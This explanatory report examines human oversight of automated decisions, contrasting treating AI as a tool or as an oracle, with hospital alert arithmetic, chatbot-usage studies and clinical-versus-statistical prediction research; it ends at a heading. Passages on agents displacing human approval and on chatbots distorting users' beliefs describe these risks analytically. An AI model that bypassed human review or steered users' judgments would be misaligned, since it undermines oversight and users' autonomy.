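# Treating AI as a tool or as an oracle: human oversight and the measurement of what automated decisions do to people

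## From prediction to decision to outcome

Automated decision-making is the use of software to make decisions about people, or to inform the people who make them. Banks use it to set interest rates, hospitals to decide which patients a nurse should see first, schools to find pupils at risk of dropping out, and courts to decide whether to release defendants before trial. Some of this software is little more than a checklist, but much of it is artificial intelligence (AI), which here usually means a statistical model that has learned from past cases to estimate something about a new one. The practice is widespread. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2019 estimate that over 60% of the US population lives in places where judges consult a risk score in pretrial decisions.

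Organisations adopt such systems because a score gives some structure to complicated casework and makes officials less likely to treat similar people differently. Yet *Bridging Predictions and Interventions* (Raji, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the evidence that these systems improve social outcomes as slim or inconsistent at best. This is partly because several steps lie between a prediction and anything that happens to a person.

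### The steps

The chain begins with data about a person, such as a credit history, a school record or a set of vital signs. A model uses the data to compute a prediction, usually a number between 0 and 1. Raji and colleagues write it as R(X) = E[Y | X], where X is the data, Y is the outcome, and E[Y | X] is the average outcome among people whose data look like X. If a defendant's score is 0.3, then by the model's estimate 30 in 100 people with similar data would miss their court date, but a judge cannot tell from the score whether this defendant is one of the 30.

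Few people act on a raw score. Somebody picks a cut-off, and everyone above it gets a label such as "high risk", which often reaches the decision-maker as a recommendation to detain someone, refuse a loan or call a doctor. The cut-off is a choice about how many people to flag, and making the model more accurate does not determine where it should be.

The next step is the decision, which is what an official, a clinician or the software itself does. The options are usually few, and the organisation or the law fixes them in advance. Raji and colleagues mention a US state law under which judges must either follow the risk score's recommendation or record their reason for deciding otherwise. The same score might lead to quite different decisions in a court without that rule. The last step is the outcome, which is what happens to the person afterwards. For example, a defendant appears for trial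 or doesn't, a borrower repays or defaults, and a pupil graduates or drops out.

A prediction can affect an outcome only by changing a decision. If a doctor learns that a patient's risk is 80% and does what she would have done anyway, the patient is no better off, however good the estimate was. Developers generally report accuracy, which describes only the prediction. Whether people benefit or are harmed also depends on the decision and what follows from it, and either can go wrong even when the prediction is accurate.

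A predictive tool can fail because its predictions are poor. The Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used hospital tool for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, had a reported "area under the curve" above 0.80. This is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. When outside researchers tested the tool on other hospital patients, it missed 67% of those with sepsis, and Liu and colleagues add that it produced alerts on 18% of all hospitalised patients. A tool can also fail at the next step if it doesn't affect people's decisions. In one trial, researchers randomly gave some employment caseworkers access to a tool that suggested the best training or job-search programme for each client. The caseworkers largely ignored it, so even good suggestions had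 little chance to help anyone.

An observational study of Wisconsin's early warning system for school dropout found weak or null effects on student success. A six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University found that a data-driven advising programme raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points. The trial is stronger evidence, but it tested a whole advising programme, of which the data was only one part, so the gain cannot be attributed to prediction alone.

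### Who stands at each step

The developer builds the model, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it in its own decisions, such as a hospital, bank or court service. The EU's AI Act makes the same distinction but calls the developer a "provider". According to Bundesnetzagentur, a German federal regulator, a provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, while a deployer uses a system under its authority. The two often know little about each other's circumstances. Many public bodies buy a model because they lack the data or staff to build one. Liu and colleagues point out that the vendor's performance figures usually come from a different population or setting. The model may therefore perform differently when the deployer uses it.

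The deployer may have a reviewer, who sees the system's output and can accept, change or reject it before it takes effect. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the data protection authority for EU institutions, calls this person the operator. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) defines an operator as someone with proper training and enough authority to override the system. Many people with the job title do not meet that definition. The affected person, at the end of the chain, is the patient, claimant, defendant or applicant. This person usually did not choose the system and may not know that it exists.

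Distinguishing a model's developer from its deployer is useful when something goes wrong. *On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers* (2023) argues that nobody can assess fairness without distinguishing the prediction from the decision. Even if a developer supplies a model with equal error rates for two groups, a deployer can still use the scores in a way that treats the groups unequally.

When someone consults an AI privately, such as by asking a chatbot whether a rash needs a doctor, they are the user, the only reviewer and the person affected. The AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use, so there is no organisation in between with a duty to check the answer.

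### How much of the chain runs without a person

The AI Act's definition of an AI system, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, covers outputs such as "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions". A deployer can therefore hand over to software more or less of the process that leads from prediction to decision. For example, a benefits agency might use software to flag suspicious claims.

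Under full automation, the software flags a claim and stops the payment with nobody involved. With a "human in the loop", an official must approve each stop before it happens. In a third arrangement, which AI Forum New Zealand's *Define Human Oversight Points* calls "human-on-the-loop", the software stops payments by itself while an official watches a screen and can block a stop or switch the system off. Or the agency may let the software stop payments unsupervised and have auditors examine a batch of stopped claims at the end of the month.

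These labels are ambiguous. *Principles into Practice*, a guide to military uses of AI, warns that many who talk of a human "in the loop" never specify which loop they mean. An official may approve every stopped payment but have no say over which claims the software flags, or over whether the agency should use the software at all. Deciding whether to use it is a matter of "human-in-command", which *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) describes as people determining the high-level functioning of the AI. Human-in-command can coexist with any of the four arrangements.

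The timing of each arrangement distinguishes it more clearly than its label. Review and supervision can prevent a wrong decision from reaching anyone, at least if the reviewer has time to act, but an audit can't. The EDPS observes that the harm may already have happened by the time auditors find an error, and that errors in cases outside the sample may never be noticed. An audit can still reveal a pattern and lead to a fix, which helps future claimants a good deal but does very little for the family that went a month without money.

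An organisation's written procedures may also differ from what its staff do. In 2017 the police in Durham, England, began using a tool that sorted suspects into low, moderate or high risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final decision, but according to the EDPS they frequently followed the tool. People tend to favour automated output even when other evidence contradicts it, which is known as automation bias. Where this bias is strong, a system with a human reviewer can work much like one without. The EDPS borrows the term "quasi-automation" for this, and recommends that deployers treat a system as if it were fully automated when reviewers rely heavily on its recommendations. However, frequent agreement does not prove that officers are deferring to the tool, because they would also often agree with a tool that was usually right.

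### A hospital alert in numbers

A hypothetical hospital has bought software that reads patients' vital signs and test results and sends an alert when it predicts that a patient will soon need intensive care or die. The alert goes to a ward nurse, who decides whether to call a doctor. The software company is the developer, the hospital is the deployer, the nurse is the reviewer, and the patient is the affected person.

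Of 10,000 patients, 500 will deteriorate. The software correctly flags 80% of them, or 400 patients. It also flags 10% of the 9,500 who will stay stable, which makes 950 false alerts.

| | Will deteriorate | Will stay stable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 400 | 950 | 1,350 |
| No alert | 100 | 8,550 | 8,650 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

Four quantities describe this table. The base rate is the share of all patients who will deteriorate, here 500 of 10,000, or 5%. Sensitivity is the share of deteriorating patients whom the software flags, here 400 of 500, or 80%. (The Epic Sepsis Model missed 67% of sepsis patients in outside testing, so its sensitivity was 33%.) Specificity is the share of stable patients whom the software does not flag, here 8,550 of 9,500, or 90%. The positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are correct, here 400 of 1,350, or about 30%.

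That last figure surprises most people. The software catches four out of five patients in danger and leaves nine out of ten stable patients alone, and still seven alerts in ten are false. The reason is that stable patients outnumber the others 19 to 1, so a small error rate among them produces more alerts than a high success rate among the few who are in danger. In general:

share of alerts that are right = (base rate × sensitivity) ÷ [base rate × sensitivity + (1 − base rate) × (1 − specificity)]

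With the hospital's figures this is 0.04 ÷ (0.04 + 0.095), or about 0.30. If the same software is used on a ward where only 1% of patients deteriorate, its sensitivity and specificity stay the same, but the share of alerts that are right drops to about 7%. On a ward where 20% deteriorate, it rises to 67%. Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel (2026), in *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning*, report a real example from Germany's public health institute. When a rapid Covid test has 80% sensitivity and 98% specificity, 2% of its positive results are right if 5 people in 10,000 carry the virus, and 81.6% are right if 1,000 in 10,000 do. A deployer who knows only the developer's sensitivity and specificity therefore can't say how often an alert will be right on its own wards. Even those two figures can shift somewhat between populations,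 according to *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*, though far less than the share of right alerts does.

Overall accuracy is the least useful figure here. The software classifies 8,950 of 10,000 patients correctly, or 89.5%, but an alarm that never sounded would save nobody and still be right about roughly 95% of them.

The invented figures are close to real ones. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) compared six warning scores on 362,926 hospital stays in one US health system, where 4.6% of patients died on a ward or went from a ward to intensive care. The best performer, a machine learning model called eCART, flagged 12.9% of stays at its high-risk cut-off and caught 76.1% of these deteriorations. Of the 46,682 stays it flagged, 12,711 (27%) involved a deterioration. It wrongly flagged just under 10%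 of the patients who stayed stable.

In the same study, lowering eCART's cut-off to the moderate-risk setting caught 1,278 more deteriorating patients and flagged 27,079 more stays, or about 21 extra alerts for each extra patient caught. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how many nurses the hospital has and what else they would be doing. None of the four quantities measures how early an alert comes, and a correct alert can still come too late for anyone to do much. At the high-risk cut-off, eCART gave a median warning of 11 hours, while the widely available Epic Deterioration Index gave 1 hour.

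Clinicians often get these numbers wrong. Hefter and colleagues gave eight such problems to 30 physicians and 56 students, and between 65% and 93% of participants got each problem wrong. The physicians did not do significantly better than the students, though senior physicians and specialists did better than residents. The study was a small online one with volunteers, but its results agree with decades of earlier work. A common mistake is to confuse sensitivity with the share of alerts that are right. For example, the nurse hears that the software catches 80% of deteriorating patients and concludes that her flagged patient has an 80% chance of deteriorating, when the chance is 30%. Counting people instead of multiplying percentages helps, which is why this report sets out the hospital example as a table of patients. *Boosting for insight and/or boosting for agency?* traces that finding to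 work by Gigerenzer and Hoffrage in 1995.

A 30% chance is still worth acting on. It is six times the base rate, and nurses who check the 1,350 flagged patients will find 400 who need help. But the software missed another 100, and no alert prompts anyone to check on them. If nurses come to take the absence of an alert as a sign that a patient is fine, these 100 could end up worse off than they would have been without the software.

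The hospital has to decide how much authority an alert deserves. The nurse could treat it as an instrument reading to check against the patient, or as an answer that settles the matter. The hospital also needs a way to find out whether it decided correctly, because the developer's figures measure only the predictions and don't show whether patients survive.

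## What it means to use an AI as a tool or as an oracle

The ward nurse in the hospital example can respond to an alert in two ways. She can recheck the patient's pulse and blood pressure, remember that this man's heart rate always climbs after physiotherapy, and then decide whether to call a doctor. Or she can call the doctor because the software flagged him, and skip other patients because it didn't flag them. The software is equally accurate in both cases, but she uses the alert differently.

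Someone who takes the tool stance treats an AI's output as one fallible input, which they interpret, check and may reject, while someone who takes the oracle stance treats it as an authoritative answer that settles the question. The term "oracle" comes from the oracle at Delphi in ancient Greece, where a priestess gave answers that people believed came from the god Apollo.

Both terms describe how a person uses an AI, regardless of how the product is labeled or how she sees herself. Whether deferring to the AI is ever right is a separate question, which depends on how reliable the output is and what the user could add to it.

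### How to recognise each stance

Whether someone is using an AI as a tool or as an oracle depends partly on who framed the question. A doctor who asks a program whether a patient's symptoms fit lupus has already decided that lupus is worth considering, while one who enters the symptoms and waits for a diagnosis has left that step to the program. The order of events matters for the same reason, since a doctor who reaches a diagnosis first has her own view to compare with the program's. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* contrasts a "triage model", in which the algorithm judges before the clinician does, with an "auditing model", in which the clinician makes a diagnosis first. In one version of the auditing model, the software flags the clinician's diagnosis only if it is missing from the software's list of plausible ones.

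It is harder than it looks to establish whether a user framed a question herself. Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026) argue in *AI as Part of Self* that AI now shapes what people attend to before they start to deliberate, so thinking of it as an instrument is inadequate. Theirs is a position paper, but the worry is reasonable, because a user may believe that a question is her own when an earlier chat suggested it.

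A second sign is whether the user sees alternatives, because she can then compare answers instead of only accepting or rejecting one. *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* describes a study in which 42 physicians diagnosed 40 cases by themselves. They then saw the AI's main diagnosis along with five others and a warning that the content might be wrong or incomplete, and diagnosed the cases again. This design strongly encourages physicians to treat the AI as a tool, although they could still copy its main diagnosis in every case.

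Using an AI as a tool also differs from using it as an oracle in who interprets the output. A person can interpret it without knowing how the model works, just as a driver can use a fuel gauge without understanding the sensor. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports interviews with clinicians who used a machine learning system in their hospital. Most couldn't explain how its logic differed from that of the older rule-based alerts, and some misunderstood the difference. They still worked its alerts into their own diagnoses and considered themselves responsible for the result.

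Whether someone uses an AI as a tool or as an oracle depends on whether anything could make them reject its output. The nurse who treats the software as a tool can say in advance what would lead her to overrule an alert, such as a patient who is sitting up and chatting and whose repeat readings are normal. If no observation could lead her to overrule an alert, she is treating the software as an oracle, even if she calls it a tool. If she checks ten alerts and accepts them all because they turn out to be right, she has still used the software as a tool.

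### The "Greek Oracle" in medicine

Doctors and programmers faced this problem decades before chatbots. In the early 1970s at the University of Pittsburgh, Jack Myers, a physician known as the "Sherlock Holmes" of American diagnosis, and Harry Pople, a computer scientist, began work on INTERNIST-1, a program meant to diagnose patients across all of internal medicine. Randolph Miller joined them as a medical student in 1973, and this account follows his 2010 paper, *A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference (QMR) Computer-Assisted Diagnosis*.

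The program relied on a knowledge base of disease profiles, each listing an average of about 85 findings. Every finding in a profile had two numbers. "Evoking strength", from 0 to 5, rated how strongly the finding pointed to the disease, and Miller compares it to a positive predictive value. "Frequency", from 1 to 5, rated how many patients with the disease have the finding, which is the finding's sensitivity. In the profile for alcoholic hepatitis, fever has a frequency of 4 and an evoking strength of 0, because most patients with the disease have a fever but fever is too common to suggest the disease.

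A consultation with INTERNIST-1 took 60 to 90 minutes. The physician translated the case into the program's vocabulary of about 5,000 findings, typed them in, and watched while the program slowly worked through the case. In 1982 the team tested it on difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. By Miller's account it performed impressively, but the test also exposed gaps. For example, a physician could enter that abdominal pain was acute or chronic, but not that it began around the navel and moved to the lower right within hours, as it often does in appendicitis.

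In what Miller calls the "Greek Oracle" model, the physician hands over the case to a diagnostic program and waits for the answer. Miller's team came to think that this model was based on a mistaken view of the user, because few clinicians lose all their diagnostic ability when a case is hard. In *The Demise of the "Greek Oracle" Model for Medical Diagnostic Systems*, Miller and Masarie (1990) described how their own attitudes had changed and attributed part of the poor uptake of diagnostic programs to early developers' over-ambitious model.

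Quick Medical Reference (QMR), the replacement for INTERNIST-1, kept its knowledge base but changed what a doctor could do with it. QMR ran on a personal computer, answered in seconds or minutes, and worked at three levels. The simplest was an electronic textbook, where a doctor could look up, for example, which diseases have findings that closely resemble those of gout. The intermediate level combined entries. Given fever, a particular heart murmur, a slightly enlarged spleen and a low red cell count, QMR listed 135 ranked possibilities, with a bacterial infection of the heart at the top. The third level offered a full consultation like INTERNIST-1's for doctors who wanted one.

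The change is especially clear in one intermediate function, in which the doctor proposed a diagnosis and QMR sorted the findings into those the diagnosis explained, those it predicted but the patient lacked, and those nobody had checked yet, which would make good next tests. So the doctor framed the question, saw the evidence against her idea, and had to decide what to do about it. Miller describes the intelligent clinician-user as the most important component of the system.

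Before QMR went on sale, the team gave free copies to physicians who signed up for a tutorial lasting three half-days at a national medical conference. The physicians expected functions that QMR lacked and overlooked ones that it had. Even highly capable doctors couldn't use it productively after a one-hour lecture, and needed to work on their own problems with an experienced user beside them. Sales of the commercial version eventually faltered, and QMR is no longer on sale. Miller hypothesises that the buyers had too little training. His history is a developer's recollection and doesn't compare the diagnoses that doctors made with the two programs, so it can't establish that the toolkit was better for patients. It does show that treating a program as a tool takes time and skill, which an organisation has to pay for.

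### Asking a chatbot what to do

A large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, takes far less effort to use than INTERNIST-1 did. Anyone can type a sentence and get a confident, specific reply. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) studied how people use these systems for subjective personal questions, such as whether to leave a job or whether a friend is angry. Such questions usually have no correct answer to check against, so the study couldn't measure over-reliance by counting how often people followed wrong answers. It looked instead at how people phrase their requests.

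They sorted requests by task and by how much of the judgment the user hands over to the AI. This gave four oracle roles, each with a counterpart that leaves the judgment to the user.

| Task | Oracle role | Example | Non-oracle role | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding oneself or others | Interpreter | "Does this text mean that she is upset?" | Contextualizer | "What are a few ways this text could be interpreted?" |
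| Judging right and wrong | Evaluator | "Am I being unreasonable for setting this boundary?" | Deliberator | "What perspectives might different people have on setting this boundary?" |
| Choosing what to do | Decision-maker | "What should my fitness goals be?" | Strategist | "What are some approaches for identifying fitness goals?" |
| Writing | Ghost-writer | "Write a text telling her I can't make it." | Editor | "Here is my draft, make it warmer but still firm" |

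An LLM labelled the messages because there were far too many for people to read. To check its labels, two experts independently labelled 219 messages. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, was 0.65 between the model and one expert and 0.71 between the model and the other. The experts agreed with each other about as much as they agreed with the model. That is decent for nine categories, but it also means that trained people often disagree about whether a message asks for a verdict.

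The researchers applied the labels to two public collections. WildChat contains ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, from which they kept about 60,000 messages with some personal element. ThoughtTrace contains about 8,500 messages from 1,058 people in 2026. Only 18% of the WildChat messages and 38% of the ThoughtTrace messages fitted any of the eight roles. People used the oracle form more than 90% of the time in both collections when they asked about the meaning of a situation or about right and wrong, but a little under half the time when they were choosing what to do. This is perhaps unsurprising, since people naturally ask "does she mean she's upset?" and few would ask for a range of interpretations.

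Fifty-two Americans donated their chat histories, which contained 140,834 messages sent between December 2022 and August 2026. The share of their personal questions in oracle form rose over time, with a correlation of 0.80 between share and date (1 would be a perfectly straight rise). Requests to interpret and to decide became relatively more common, while requests for a range of approaches became relatively less common.

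The evidence for this rise is weaker than that correlation suggests. Oracle requests increased from 7.3% to 13.0% of all messages, but the increase was not statistically significant (p = 0.11). The earliest three-month period contains only 82 messages from 3 people, so 7.3% is about six messages, while the latest period contains 23,714 messages from all 52 people. Cheng and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't fully separate changes in people's habits from changes in the models or in who was using them. In the last two years of the data, people asked for ghost-writing, one of the oracle roles, less often in conversations about both work and relationships.

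The donors were also an unusual group. Of the 932 people who started the survey, 139 qualified because they regularly discussed personal matters with ChatGPT or Claude and had more than 50 past conversations. Only 52 of those finished. Their histories are weak evidence about people who use chatbots occasionally or only for work.

Most donors misjudged how they used AI. Before seeing their data, they ranked the ways they used it, and only 12 of the 52 correctly named their most frequent one. As a group they ranked "decision-maker" fourth, when it was first, and "deliberator" second, when it was second to last. Some of this gap may come from the wording of the survey, which described the deliberator as helping the user "get more information to make a judgment". Someone who looks up facts before deciding could reasonably choose that description, but the labelling system would not have assigned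 a factual question to any of the roles. The description of the decision-maker, "Decide what I should do", is clear, so wording can't explain why people under-reported it. This is a reason to be cautious about interviews in which clinicians, or anyone else, say they keep the final judgment.

Most donors accepted the analysis as accurate, and two thirds expressed surprise. They were more divided about whether they used AI too much, with 25 saying the amount was about right, 23 saying it was more than they would like, and 4 saying it was less. When asked how an AI should answer personal questions, 24 wanted an equal balance between giving direction and helping them reason for themselves, and only 6 leaned towards being told what to do.

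Cheng and colleagues then looked for causes in two further studies. In an experiment, 520 people discussed a personal decision with a chat partner. Some knew it was an AI, while the others thought they were talking to a person, who was in fact played by an LLM. Those who knew phrased 20.0% of their messages as oracle requests, against 11.1% in the other group. The groups hardly differed in their first messages, which they wrote before their partner had replied (29.7% and 26.4%, a difference that could easily be chance). Because the gap appeared later in the conversation, it may be due as much to how the AI answered as to what people believed about it. The two groups changed their minds about the decision by nearly the same amount.

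The other study drew on 95,405 messages from 1,015 people whom researchers had randomly assigned to one of three chatbots for three weeks. One chatbot affirmed whatever users said, one challenged them, and a balanced one did neither. Oracle requests made up 5.4% of messages to the affirming chatbot, 5.5% to the challenging one and 4.4% to the balanced one. Because assignment was random, this is good evidence that a model's behaviour affects how people question it, although the difference is only about one message in a hundred.

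Developers could make models give fewer verdicts. Cheng and colleagues did this by adding a note telling the models that the user wanted to work the matter out alone and, for some smaller models, by training. Crowdworkers shown both kinds of reply preferred the verdicts at first, but they chose the replies without verdicts when asked which would help them form their own interpretation. A company that trains its models on users' immediate ratings would therefore tend to get more verdicts.

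These figures all describe how people ask, while the stances defined above concern what people do with the answer, and the two don't always match. Someone who types "should I quit?" may argue with the reply for an hour, and someone who asks for five options may take whichever comes first. Cheng and colleagues point to research on coin flips, which found that people's feelings about the result reflected what they had wanted beforehand. Disappointment could therefore inform the choice even though the result itself was random. Ancient oracles could serve a similar purpose, because their answers were often so vague that visitors had to interpret them. A chatbot's specific, personal answer leaves less room for interpretation.

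### Users who hand over more than a question

*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, looked for more serious cases in 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. It searched for "disempowerment potential", meaning the risk that a conversation would lead a user to form false beliefs, make value judgments that were not really their own, or act against their own values. It reports severe potential in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, with higher rates in personal areas such as relationships. According to BOOM's *Anthropic Paper Flags ‘Disempowerment’ Risks in Real-World AI Chats*, the researchers found signs of distorted beliefs in 1 in 1,300 conversations and of distorted actions in 1 in 6,000.

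The researchers also counted circumstances that make such harm more likely. One of these, "authority projection", is an extreme form of treating an AI as an oracle. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that it appeared in 1 in 3,900 conversations, and that some users treated Claude as an authority figure and called it their master. User vulnerability was much more common, at 1 in 300. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more frequent between late 2024 and late 2025. Anthropic says the reasons are unclear. Possible reasons include a change in who uses Claude or a greater willingness to raise sensitive subjects.

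One in 3,900 conversations is far below the 13.0% of messages that Cheng and colleagues labelled as oracle requests in the latest donated data. The units differ, but the main reason for the gap is that the researchers were counting different things. Anthropic distinguishes a person who asks "should I send this now?" from one who delegates all decisions to Claude. Cheng and colleagues' scheme would count the first person's message as an oracle request, because the person is asking the model to approve a decision. Oracle requests are therefore common, but people rarely hand over all their decisions. Even rare events add up across many conversations, and *Who's in Charge?* estimates that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort a user's beliefs.

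In *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage*, a post announcing the paper, Anthropic says that AI's influence in people's personal lives is helpful in the vast majority of cases. Anthropic is judging its own product, though it also published the unflattering figures. A reader of the post raised the concern that a chatbot's good advice might gradually weaken a person's habit of deciding alone, even if each conversation looked helpful by itself. A study of a single week can't detect that. The donated histories cover a long enough period, but they don't measure how well people decide without help.

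### The same words in AI theory

The literature on AI risk uses "tool" and "oracle" differently, as names for kinds of machine. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed the tool AI in 2011, in a debate about how dangerous very capable AI would be. In his definitions, quoted in Stuart Armstrong's *Tools versus agents*, a tool AI and an agent AI both begin by calculating which action would most increase some quantity, given the available data. The agent then carries out that action, while the tool summarises the calculation for a person, including the action's probable results and other actions that score well. Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes, displays the best one, and lets the user change the settings or ignore the route.

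The philosopher Nick Bostrom divides machines differently in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). According to *Superintelligence 15*, a reading-group summary, Bostrom's oracle only answers questions. His "genie" carries out a command and then waits for another, and his "sovereign" acts on its own to pursue long-range objectives. He counts a pocket calculator as a narrow oracle. An oracle in this sense need not be trusted. Bostrom treats it mainly as a way to contain a powerful machine by limiting it to giving answers.

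These categories don't determine whether people treat a machine as a tool or as an oracle. INTERNIST-1 and QMR only answered questions, so both were oracles in Bostrom's sense. Both were also tools in Karnofsky's sense, because they displayed results and left the treatment to a doctor. Miller and Masarie gave up the Greek Oracle because of a difference in what the doctor did, which neither scheme captures. People can therefore use a machine that only answers questions as a tool, or they can treat its answers as final.

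A machine's design can still make one stance much easier than the other. Armstrong objects that a tool AI's best plan might be to fund a certain laboratory and send a certain email to a politician. A person couldn't tell where those steps would lead and would have to rely on the machine's own summary. He is imagining a machine far more capable than its user, but any user who can check an output only against the machine's explanation of it has little basis for rejecting it.

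In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the writer Gwern makes a different objection to Karnofsky's proposal, which is that agents will displace machines that only advise. Agents should learn better, because they can choose which data to gather and how to use their computing power. They also save time, because nobody has to approve each step. If a person accounts for a share h of the time a decision takes, speeding up the machine can make the whole process at most 1/h times faster. For example, a trading firm whose human overseer accounts for half the delay can at most double its speed with faster machines, while a rival with no overseer has no such limit.

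This argument is mainly about what people will build and buy. It doesn't show that people can't check a machine's advice, and it has less force where speed matters little. A hospital, for example, doesn't lose patients to a competitor because a nurse spent four minutes at a bedside. But Gwern also predicts that the more people use and trust a tool AI, the less they will check its answers before acting on them. If so, people who start out treating an AI as a tool will tend to end up treating it as an oracle, even if the AI doesn't change. Experiments on how people respond to wrong advice can test this prediction.

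### Four test cases

Whether someone treats a system as a tool or as an oracle depends on the question, and one person can defer to it on a narrow question while using its answer as a tool for a broader one. Take a pocket calculator, which shows one answer and no alternatives, and which almost nobody checks. Suppose a nurse needs 750 mg of a drug that comes at 50 mg per millilitre. She divides on the calculator, reads 15, and draws up 15 ml. If her finger slips and she types 7,500, the display shows 150, and she stops because no syringe on the ward holds that much. She relies on the calculator for the division but judges the dose herself. A list of alternatives helps the tool stance, but the example shows it isn't essential.

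A driver can change her stance toward the same satellite navigation device. Before leaving, she compares three routes and picks a slower one because it avoids a mountain pass. On the road, she hears one instruction at a time and has seconds to act, so she mostly obeys. One commenter on *Superintelligence 15* classes navigation assistants as genies, which seems a stretch because the device can't steer the car. Her stance becomes visible when the device tells her to drive past a "road closed" sign, because she will turn round if she has been using it as a tool. Navigation also creates a problem that no single driver can see. Gwern notes that when many drivers follow the same advice, they change the traffic that the advice was about and may make an area's congestion worse.

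A chess engine meets nearly every condition for the tool stance. It can list several candidate moves with a score for each, and the player chooses. Gwern writes that in "advanced chess", where people compete with the help of engines, grandmasters at first chose most moves themselves and used the engine to catch blunders. Later, players relied mostly on the engine but won games by choosing well among its suggestions. From about 2007, he writes, wins came increasingly from human mistakes, such as clicking on the wrong square, and people now contribute mostly by preparing opening moves in advance. By that stage a player could still reject the engine's move, but seldom had a good reason to. A user who can reject a machine's output is formally a reviewer, but her review improves decisions only if she has relevant knowledge that the machine lacks.

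The last case is an agent that acts before anyone reads its output. Suppose someone lets an AI agent answer her email, and it declines an invitation while she is asleep. She didn't interpret, check or reject the reply, because she had nothing to read. In effect she accepted every reply in advance, which amounts to taking the oracle stance towards all of them. She could restore the tool stance by having the agent save its replies as drafts. Bostrom allows for a similar arrangement, in which a genie describes what it will do before doing it. Drafts would work for email, because she can read a whole reply in a few seconds and knows the people involved. They would work less well if an agent proposed 400 changes to a company's accounts and summarised them in a paragraph, since she would be relying on the agent's own description of the changes. In that case she might do better to let the agent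 act without her approval only where she can undo the result.

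## When deferring to a machine is justified

A chess player who overrules a strong engine usually makes her position worse, and a driver who ignores her fuel gauge may run out of petrol. It isn't always wise to second-guess a machine, so the tool stance needs an argument. One version has four premises:

1. An AI's outputs are sometimes wrong, and the wrong ones look like the right ones.
2. Users hold facts or values that the system lacks.
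3. Users can use those facts and values to tell good outputs from bad.
4. Whoever answers for a decision must be able to give reasons for it.

If the first three claims are true, a user who checks outputs will catch errors that a more trusting user would miss. The fourth claim is a reason to involve human judgment even where checking catches nothing. Few people deny that AI makes hidden errors or that users know things it doesn't. Most of the dispute is about whether users can tell good outputs from bad.

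### Errors that look like correct answers

The 950 false alerts in the hospital example look exactly like the 400 correct ones. Human experts tend to show more signs that they may be wrong, such as hesitating or contradicting themselves. Lange (2025) argues in *Epistemic Deference to AI* that AI systems lack these signs, because they show no self-doubt and users often can't follow how they reached an answer.

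Asking an AI for sources doesn't reliably show when to defer to it. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered clinical questions alone and with an LLM, and their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When a physician had been wrong and the LLM was right, the physician switched to its answer 77% of the time if a citation supported it and 34% of the time if none did. But physicians resisted only 35% of wrong answers that had a supporting citation, compared with 92% of those that had none. Citations were a sensible sign of quality to use, but they misled physicians when the LLM was wrong. Answers with and without support may have differed in other ways, so the citations might not account for the whole gap.

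AI makes errors that are hard to see, but so do people. A doctor can also be confidently wrong, so hidden errors alone give her no reason to prefer her own judgment to the machine's unless she has information that the machine lacks.

### What the user knows

The standard example of when to override a prediction comes from Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota. A sociologist has an equation that predicts whether people will go to the cinema, and it gives a certain professor an 84% chance of going on Friday night. Anyone who then learned that the professor had broken his leg and was in a hip cast would ignore the equation.

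Knowing more doesn't always lead to better predictions. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, describe a 1943 study of college counsellors who predicted new students' grades. A simple equation used only each student's school record and score on an aptitude test. The counsellors had both, plus a personality inventory, an interests inventory, an eight-page form about the student's life, notes from a preliminary interviewer and an interview of their own. They predicted women's grades about as well as the equation did, and men's grades less well.

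### Clinical and statistical prediction

Psychologists have compared human judgment with mechanical prediction for almost a century. In "clinical" prediction a person thinks over the evidence and reaches a judgment, while in "statistical" or "mechanical" prediction a fixed procedure combines the evidence. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess studied 3,000 parolees in Illinois. His procedure counted how many of 21 factors, such as the type of crime and the number of earlier offences, were in a parolee's favour. Three prison psychiatrists predicted successes slightly better than the count did but failures much worse, and they left many cases undecided.

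In 1954 Meehl reviewed about 20 comparisons of clinical and statistical prediction, and the statistical method did as well or better in all of them. By 1996 Grove and Meehl had 136 studies of health and human behaviour. The mechanical method was clearly better in 64, the two were about equal in 64, and the clinicians were clearly better in 8. "Clearly" here means a gap like that between 50% and 60% correct. The clinicians had more information than the formula in most of the studies and never had less. Their experience and training made little difference. In *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, Grove, Zald and colleagues put the average advantage of mechanical prediction at about 10%.

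Such crude formulas outperform people partly because they apply the same weights every time. People give the same fact more weight on one day than on another, and often the wrong weight on both days.

These results don't automatically apply to modern AI. The researchers had checked their formulas against what happened to parolees and students. A chatbot that answers a question about parole may not have been tested this way, however capable it is in general. The research therefore supports deferring to procedures tested on the task at hand. It also puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims to judge better than such a procedure.

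### The arithmetic of an override

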